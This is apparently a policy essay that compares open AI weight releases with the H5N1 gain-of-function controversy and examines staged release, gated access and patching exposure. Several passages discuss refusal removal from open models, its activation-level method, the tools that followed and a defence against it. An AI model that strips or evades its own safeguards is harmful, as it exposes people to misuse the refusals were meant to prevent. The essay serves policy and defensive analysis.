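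The replacement came on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The two H5N1 studies set out to make the virus more transmissible, so the ban would almost certainly cover them. If an experiment only might lead to a banned outcome, a single independent body must review it before an agency funds it. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

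The new policy is meant to stop the experiment from happening, whereas in 2011 the board was deciding how much of a paper people should read. On publication, the policy only suggests that journals consider extra review for manuscripts about potentially dangerous work.

Reactions were mixed, even among people who wanted stricter rules. Huxiu reports that Lipsitch thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, while Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The government set a mid-November 2026 deadline for detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until agencies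 have issued it and set up the review body.

The policy does not restrict most purely computational research, including AI models that design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity on the government's list of concerns. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will monitor this work instead of refusing to fund it.

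### Publishing a way to remove refusals

Comparisons between these papers and open AI models tend to treat two decisions as one. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues decided to publish a method of removing refusals. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba had separately decided to publish the weights of the models it worked on. A virology paper is much more like the method than the weights, because readers learn how to do something but have to supply everything else.

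No public body was responsible for reviewing the refusal finding before publication, so the researchers decided for themselves whether to publish it. Arditi and colleagues released their code with the paper and hoped the work would inform the debate about responsible release. Arditi's remark to Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn", appeared in an article about whether Hugging Face should host modified models, and it isn't an admission that the paper should have stayed private.

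The researchers' main reason for publishing was that people could already remove refusals by retraining. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give a way to test that reason in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether published research will help people who want to cause harm more than it helps people trying to prevent it. Publishing does less damage if attackers would have discovered the same thing anyway. But they don't think researchers should excuse a paper because another scientist will publish the result soon, or because it adds only a little to the existing literature. They would have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise each paper makes the next one look harmless.

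Publishing the refusal finding partly passes this stricter test. Further training is the usual way to adapt an open model, so attackers would probably have noticed that it removes refusals even if no scientist had written about it. They were less likely to discover the activation-level method on their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe also predict that a publication most benefits people skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to have discovered it. A paper helps near-experts, and code also helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper. They warn that even a paper without code often leads others to make the result easier to use. That is roughly what happened here, although the researchers had released code from the start. The single-command tool appeared 17 months after the paper.

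The paper also helped defenders. It gave safety researchers a cheap way to test what a model can do without its refusals, and gave people building safeguards a specific attack to defend against. It may also have alerted people to the danger, though Shevlane and Dafoe expect little benefit from this when the danger is already obvious, and Lermen and colleagues had given much the same warning in 2023. Still, a demonstration can reach people who don't read research papers. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of modified models in April 2026, and one called it frightening how readily available such software was.

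On balance, the decision to publish looks defensible, but the case for including ready-to-run code was weaker than the case for publishing the finding. Safety researchers could have rebuilt the code from the paper with some effort, while most hobbyists couldn't have. Withholding the code would probably have delayed easy-to-use tools by months at most.

### Instructions and a working model

Someone who read the H5N1 papers in 2012 would still have needed the virus, a high-security laboratory and years of training to repeat the work. Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm. That record is only slightly reassuring about open models, because a person who downloads a model may be able to misuse it without the skills and equipment that readers of the papers lacked.

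Weights are a working product, so the nearest equivalent in virology to releasing them would be mailing samples of the modified virus to anyone who asked. In other ways, this comparison makes open models sound too dangerous. A virus can spread by itself once it gets out, but a model does nothing until someone runs it. Almost nobody outside a laboratory has a good use for a more contagious flu virus, whereas most people who download a model use it for something harmless. The H5N1 researchers could also deliver much of their benefit through the papers alone, but a clinic that wants to keep its patient records private needs the model itself.

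The difference between instructions and a product matters more for some types of harm than for others. A hacking model can search for a flaw, write the attack and run it, so a user who downloads the model gets much of the skill too. In biology, a model can explain a procedure and answer questions about what went wrong, but it can't supply a pathogen or do the laboratory work. An open model is more like a research paper in that case, though its ability to answer questions makes it more helpful than a paper alone, especially for a novice.

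Shevlane and Dafoe's point about who benefits applies even more strongly to weights than to the method. Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but many can run one or rent access to one. Publishing the weights therefore helps almost everyone who can use a leading model but can't train one. Shevlane and Dafoe say that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable, in answer to the argument that publication changes little because hostile governments could build the same thing.

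### Whether a defence can follow

OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 gradually in 2019 and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where people often publish a flaw once the software's maker has had time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers had adopted this practice without checking that the conditions for it held. The table lists the examples they use to contrast software with several other fields, then applies the same two questions to the refusal method and to weights.

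| What someone publishes | Is there a good defence? | How easily does it reach everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in ordinary software | Usually, often within weeks | Automatically, in many cases |
| How to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key (2003) | Only a different system of locks | One building at a time |
| How to make a new virus | Sometimes, but HIV still has no vaccine | Slowly |
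| How to enrich uranium, in the 1960s | Almost none | No defence to spread |
| How to switch off a model's refusals | Partial | Only through new models |
| The weights of a model good at hacking | Often, by repairing the flaws it finds | Quickly for some software, slowly for the rest |
| The weights of a model good at dangerous biology | Partial | Slowly |

The refusal method resembles the master-key discovery more than an ordinary software flaw. The researcher who found the weakness in the locks came from computer security, where publishing weaknesses is normal, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. They had a point, because owners would have had to replace locks all over the world by hand. The activation-level attack requires the weights, so it works best on models whose existing copies the developer can't repair. A computer security researcher might have warned Meta or Alibaba a few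 months early, which would have given them time to change their next model but wouldn't have protected the one they had already released.

Defences against the method have been slow to follow. *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026) describes one that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in September 2026, more than two years after the finding. It edits the weights of a finished model and needs far less computation than defences that require training. On a Llama 3 model, it reduced the success rate of the standard activation-level attack from 85 to 1.8 percent and that of an automated attack on the weights from 88.7 to 18 percent. These are the researchers' own results, and earlier defences did much worse when outsiders tested them. Developers have to apply the defence before they publish a model, so older models remain as easy to modify as before.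 An attacker who fails with one method can also try retraining the model.

For weights, the answer depends on what the model is good at. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. They mention criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. No software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

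They were writing in 2020, before models could find serious software flaws by themselves. When a model is used for hacking, the weakness is usually in software, which defenders may be able to repair. Their conclusion therefore fits fraud and fake images better than cyberattacks. It also leaves out every benefit unrelated to security, as they acknowledge, so it can't settle by itself whether to publish anything.

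### Publishing only part

The board first planned to publish the conclusions of the H5N1 papers and give the methods only to scientists with a good reason to see them. This was unworkable in the time available, because someone would have had to decide which scientists in many countries qualified and stop them from passing the details on.

Withholding part of the refusal method would have been easier but might have achieved little. Lermen and colleagues withheld their exact method in 2023, but Volkov published a cheaper one within a year. The central result about refusal also fits in one sentence. A specialist who read only that sentence would have known where to look, just as a virologist who read only the H5N1 conclusions would have known that an airborne version was possible.

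A developer can't redact a set of weights the way a journal can redact a paper. The closest equivalent is filtering the training data. But a developer has an option the journals lacked, which is to keep the weights and let people use the model through its own service. Users then get many of the benefits without a copy of the file. Hosted access already works at enormous scale, whereas the virologists would have had to invent a system for sharing secret methods.

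### Asking before the work

The flu teams set out to learn whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, so a reviewer could have raised the danger when the teams applied for funding. That was also the right time to raise it, because the transmissible virus was a hazard as soon as it existed.

AI developers are in a different position. They can predict a model's general ability from its size and training, but they often don't know what dangerous things it can do until they test it, so a review before training would rely on guesses. A finished model is much less dangerous on its developer's servers than after publication, though a thief might still steal it. A review after training can therefore come in time if the developer hasn't released the weights, and it can examine the actual model instead of a proposal. The H5N1 case supports early review, but for weights that means before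 release, not necessarily before training.

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, recommends that testers check how well a model's refusals resist removal before anyone publishes the weights. It also criticizes developers for measuring safety in private, against standards they set themselves. That criticism is fair, but reviewers would learn more from testing what the model can do once its refusals are removed. Nearly every current model would fail a test of resistance, including many that are too weak to do much harm.

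Reviewing research like Arditi's in advance would be harder to justify. The project's purpose was to understand how refusal works, and many studies of a model's activations never produce anything an attacker could use. A committee that had to approve all of them would delay a lot of useful safety research to catch a few risky results. The 2025 funding suspension did this kind of harm when it stopped many projects on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. For a paper like Arditi's, a quick check shortly before publication makes more sense, particularly to decide whether to include code.

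### Which lessons carry over

The most useful lesson for releasing weights is that independent reviewers should also check work declared safe. Under the U.S. Government policy, researchers must state in writing whether their work could be dangerous, and the independent review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which they conclude it isn't. Members of the body must have no conflicts of interest. Developers of open models mostly judge their own releases, and a review that covers only the models they call dangerous would miss any they have wrongly judged safe. Outside testers could check a random sample of the models declared safe with modest effort, because copying a model for testing is easy.

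The H5N1 dispute also shows why rules need clear definitions. Scientists still can't be sure which experiments the new policy forbids, partly because nobody can measure "significant negative societal consequences" in advance. Model reviewers have an advantage because they can run the same test on every model and publish a cutoff score, as long as they accept that the score is only a rough guide to real harm.

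For activation-level jailbreaking, the lesson is to decide separately whether to release the finding, the code and any easy-to-use tool. Researchers can explain an attack well enough for others to check it without making it convenient to use. It also helps to ask what rule the whole field should follow, because the unilateralist's curse applies to researchers as well as to developers.

Other lessons don't transfer to either decision. Much of the alarm about gain-of-function research since 2014 has been about accidents, and neither a paper about refusals nor a file of weights can cause a laboratory infection. American policy on gain-of-function research also works mainly through federal grants. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would need a new law. The developers of the leading open models are mostly private companies, many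 of them Chinese, and Arditi's affiliation on the 2024 paper was "Independent".

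## What staged release can still achieve

Staged release means widening access to a model in steps, for example from vetted testers to a hosted service and then to published weights. Before the last step, a developer can give defenders time to prepare, find out what the model can do, and decide to go no further. Staging can't make the published weights safer because, as CAISI notes, people who run a model themselves can get round its safeguards. Developers have used the time before publication very differently.

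### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, but OpenAI at first published only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

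This kind of staged release relied on the small versions of GPT-2 writing worse text than the large one. Changing their weights with little compute would not have closed that gap. The staging didn't depend on refusals, which GPT-2 had never learned.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The version released in August had scored 6.72, and the small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, though it didn't think that was accurate enough to rely on alone.

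The lack of known misuse is hard to interpret. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or the delay may have helped, and OpenAI couldn't see how people used the versions they downloaded. OpenAI also didn't fully control the timing, because in August two graduate students published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the GPT-2 decision as the beginning of OpenAI's retreat from fully open releases. OpenAI offered its next large model, GPT-3, only through its own service, and didn't publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025.

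### LLaMA: a gate that held for a week

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. It gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted them where anyone could download them.

Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. They did not have to remove any refusals, because LLaMA was a base model without refusal training. In July, Meta released Llama 2, the next generation, which almost anyone could download and use commercially.

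A week was too short to learn much about misuse. Meta had also given every approved researcher the complete file, so it could control access only as long as all of them kept the file private.

### GLM-5.3: two weeks

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said that it would publish the weights about two weeks later. Baptista and Chen report that a group of launch partners would get access first and that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to the best of Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before. (Concordia AI later wrote its guide to open-weight risks with Z.AI.)

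Z.ai withheld the model's weights for two weeks, but people could use the model during that time. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by the Italian technology company noze, described the model on 18 August as available through an online service. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Any head start the partners had over ordinary customers therefore seems to have been short.

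The delay also couldn't stop a well-funded rival from trying to train a similar model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and that all the improvement came from further training. The card also says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", which is a good reason to test between the end of training and release.

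Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The model card doesn't include the results. In *GLM-5.3*, an article for a German trade site, Cornelißen (2026) concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved, but finds it notable that a company known for quick releases delayed at all.

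The public accounts of the release don't mention any result that would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private, though the company may have had a private criterion. It announced the timetable before it had finished testing, which suggests that it had already decided to publish and was only choosing when. Tse and colleagues, three of whom represent Z.ai, write in their guide that the full weights came out only once the evaluations and preparations were complete. But completing the evaluations doesn't mean the model passed them, and Tse and colleagues also write that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

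Z.ai announced the download on 28 August, though a second article, noze's *GLM-5.3*, dates the weights to 25 August. It describes the licence as close to the standard, very permissive MIT licence, with an added condition. Companies that sell access to AI models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. This condition affects the largest cloud companies, which are the easiest to hold to account, but not small hosts such as the start-up that was selling a modified GLM-5.3 within days.

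By 2 September, people had downloaded the full model 94,403 times. It has 753 billion weights, while the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has about 320 billion. Even the most compressed copy of the full model takes up 217 gigabytes, so most people who download it need expensive machines or a hosting service. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified or used the published weights.

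### Project Glasswing: defenders first

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. They used the model without receiving its weights. In June, the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet the company's security requirements before joining.

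*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary precautions with what it calls the permanent approach of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic described its restriction as an interim measure until it had safeguards strong enough to offer such models to everyone. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos 5 as a version of the generally available Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards removed, so Anthropic has partly done this. But none of these steps leads to published weights, so in that respect the restriction is permanent.

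Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, in addition to the partners' own searches. The model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, including some unchecked ones that maintainers had asked for, and only 75 of these 530 had been patched.

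In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds the low number of patches suspicious and objects that Anthropic expects people to trust results it won't describe in detail. Anthropic says the number is low because many reports were recent, it probably missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how much the project achieved.

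Early access also mainly protects those who have it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws while testing the model, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools. Z.ai argued against restriction on these grounds, saying smaller security teams and open-source developers should have the tools too.

Because Anthropic kept the weights, it could still reverse a release, as it did when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But it couldn't control how long its partners' advantage lasted. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than three months later. In Anthropic's tests, that model built working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview.

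### How much exposure a delay removes

A calculation shows what defenders can do with a head start. Suppose a new model could help attackers exploit any of 1,000 serious flaws in common software. Defenders get the model first and find 100 of the flaws a week. Each patch takes two weeks, about the average Anthropic reports, so defenders finish no patches in the first two weeks and *p* a week after that. Attackers can't exploit any flaws until the developer publishes the weights, *D* weeks after the defenders start. Assume that everyone installs each patch immediately and that defenders keep working at the same pace after publication.

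If the delay is at least two weeks, the number of flaws still open on release day is:

open = 1,000 − *p* × (*D* − 2)

We can measure exposure in flaw-weeks. One flaw-week is one flaw that stays open for one week while attackers have the model. After release, the number of open flaws falls steadily to zero, so the total exposure is:

exposure = open² / (2 × *p*)

If the developer publishes immediately, all 1,000 flaws also stay open for the two weeks before the first patch, which adds 2,000 flaw-weeks. At 10 patches a week, total exposure is 52,000 flaw-weeks. A 13-week delay leaves 890 flaws open on release day and reduces the total by 24 percent, to about 39,600.

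| Delay | Open at release, 10 patches a week | Exposure removed | Open at release, 40 patches a week | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1,000 | 4% | 1,000 | 14% |
| Three months (13 weeks) | 890 | 24% | 560 | 73% |
| Six months (26 weeks) | 760 | 44% | 40 | More than 99% |

Finding flaws faster wouldn't help. If defenders found 200 a week instead of 100, every number in the table would stay the same, because the extra flaws would add to the backlog of unpatched ones. Doubling the patching rate from 10 to 20 a week would raise the benefit of a three-month delay from 24 to 44 percent.

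The slower rate is closer to what happened with open-source software in the spring. About seven weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic had counted 75 patches, or roughly 11 a week, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can be much faster. In three weeks, business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, although those flaws weren't necessarily as serious.

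Two weeks is also short by the software industry's standards. People who find a flaw conventionally wait 90 days before publishing it, so that the maker can fix it and users can update. According to noze, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 findings on 18 August, ten days before the company announced the weights, and 2,383 of them were still under embargo. Most of the disclosure process therefore lay ahead, though some of the embargoed flaws may already have had patches.

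The calculation is too optimistic about how many machines will install patches. If one machine in five never gets updates, those machines stay exposed to every flaw however long the developer waits. Publishing a patch can put them at greater risk, because attackers can now use AI to work out the flaw from the patch.

It also assumes that attackers have no other model. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model after three weeks, a planned six-month delay protects people for only those three weeks. Delays by different developers can add up, though. Organisations that joined Project Glasswing at the start had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months when the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, so their head start was much longer than two weeks. Maintainers outside the project had to rely on the models already on sale and on whatever help Z.ai gave them in August.

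### Where nothing can be patched

If *p* is zero, all 1,000 flaws are still open on release day whether the delay lasts two weeks or six months. Biology is close to this case because nobody can send out an update that protects people from a new virus. Delay still postpones the harm, and half a year without an attack is worth having. It could also give a government time to stock protective equipment or check that companies selling made-to-order DNA screen their customers. But after six months of this work, people may be almost as vulnerable as before. Fake sexual images and voice fraud are similar.

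In these cases, a stage is useful mainly if what the developer learns from it could stop the release. Thinking Machines accepts that some models may never reach the last stage, but it hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what change in a model's abilities should pause the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. The company says it plans to publish stop conditions later.

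A developer could write its rules for release before the first stage. For example, it could decide not to publish the weights if a copy of the model with refusals removed gives novices more help with a dangerous laboratory task than any model they can already download. Such a rule is imperfect because tests measure real danger only roughly. But without one, commercial pressure and a promised date both push the developer towards release, and almost any test result can look good enough.

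Thinking Machines proposes monitored public access partly to reveal patterns of misuse before removing a model's controls. This hosted stage can reveal that a model is more dangerous than expected, but seeing little misuse is weak evidence that publishing the weights is safe. Careless offenders may show up, but a careful criminal has good reason to wait for the weights, particularly if the developer has announced a release date.

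### Stopping partway

A developer that decides not to publish can still offer more than an ordinary chat service. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, described six degrees of access in 2023. They run from fully closed through gradual release, hosted use, use through a programming interface and download to fully open, where people get the data and code as well as the weights. Several forms of access fall between a closed model and a free download:

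| Form of access | What it allows | Control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted use by vetted defenders | Finding and fixing flaws early | Can monitor, limit or end it |
| Monitored use by the public | Ordinary work | Can monitor, limit or end it |
| Hosted retraining | Adapting a model to new data and tasks | Can monitor or end it, though users may weaken refusals |
| Researchers' access to the model's internals, on the developer's machines | Studying activations and testing for the worst case | Can monitor or end it |
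| Download for approved users | Almost anything | Contracts and legal action |

Thinking Machines argues that hosted retraining offers many of the benefits of open weights, because users can adapt the model with their own data while the company keeps the weights. It sells such a service, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But hosting does give the provider more control than releasing the weights would, because it can still close the account of a customer who trains away the refusals. A clinic that needs to keep its records on its own premises gets little from this arrangement.

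A gated download would serve the clinic better. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some future weights might be available only to verified users. Özcan and colleagues also argue for tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed. Tse and colleagues think controlled downloads keep many of the benefits of openness without the full risk of publication.

Every approved user has a complete copy of the weights and could leak it. If each of 20 users has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 18 percent. With 200 users, it is 87 percent. A user could leak the weights deliberately, or a thief could break into the least secure user's computers. Because refusals are so easy to remove, a modified copy would probably appear soon after a leak, and the developer couldn't return to the earlier stage.

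Hidden marks in the weights could help a developer identify the user who leaked them, even after someone modifies the model. But Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat these marks with some effort, and identifying the user doesn't recover the leaked weights. Encryption might do more by letting a downloaded model run only after authorised decryption, but nobody has yet shown that this works for the largest models. Until someone does, a developer that isn't ready for everyone to have a model has to keep the weights on machines it controls.
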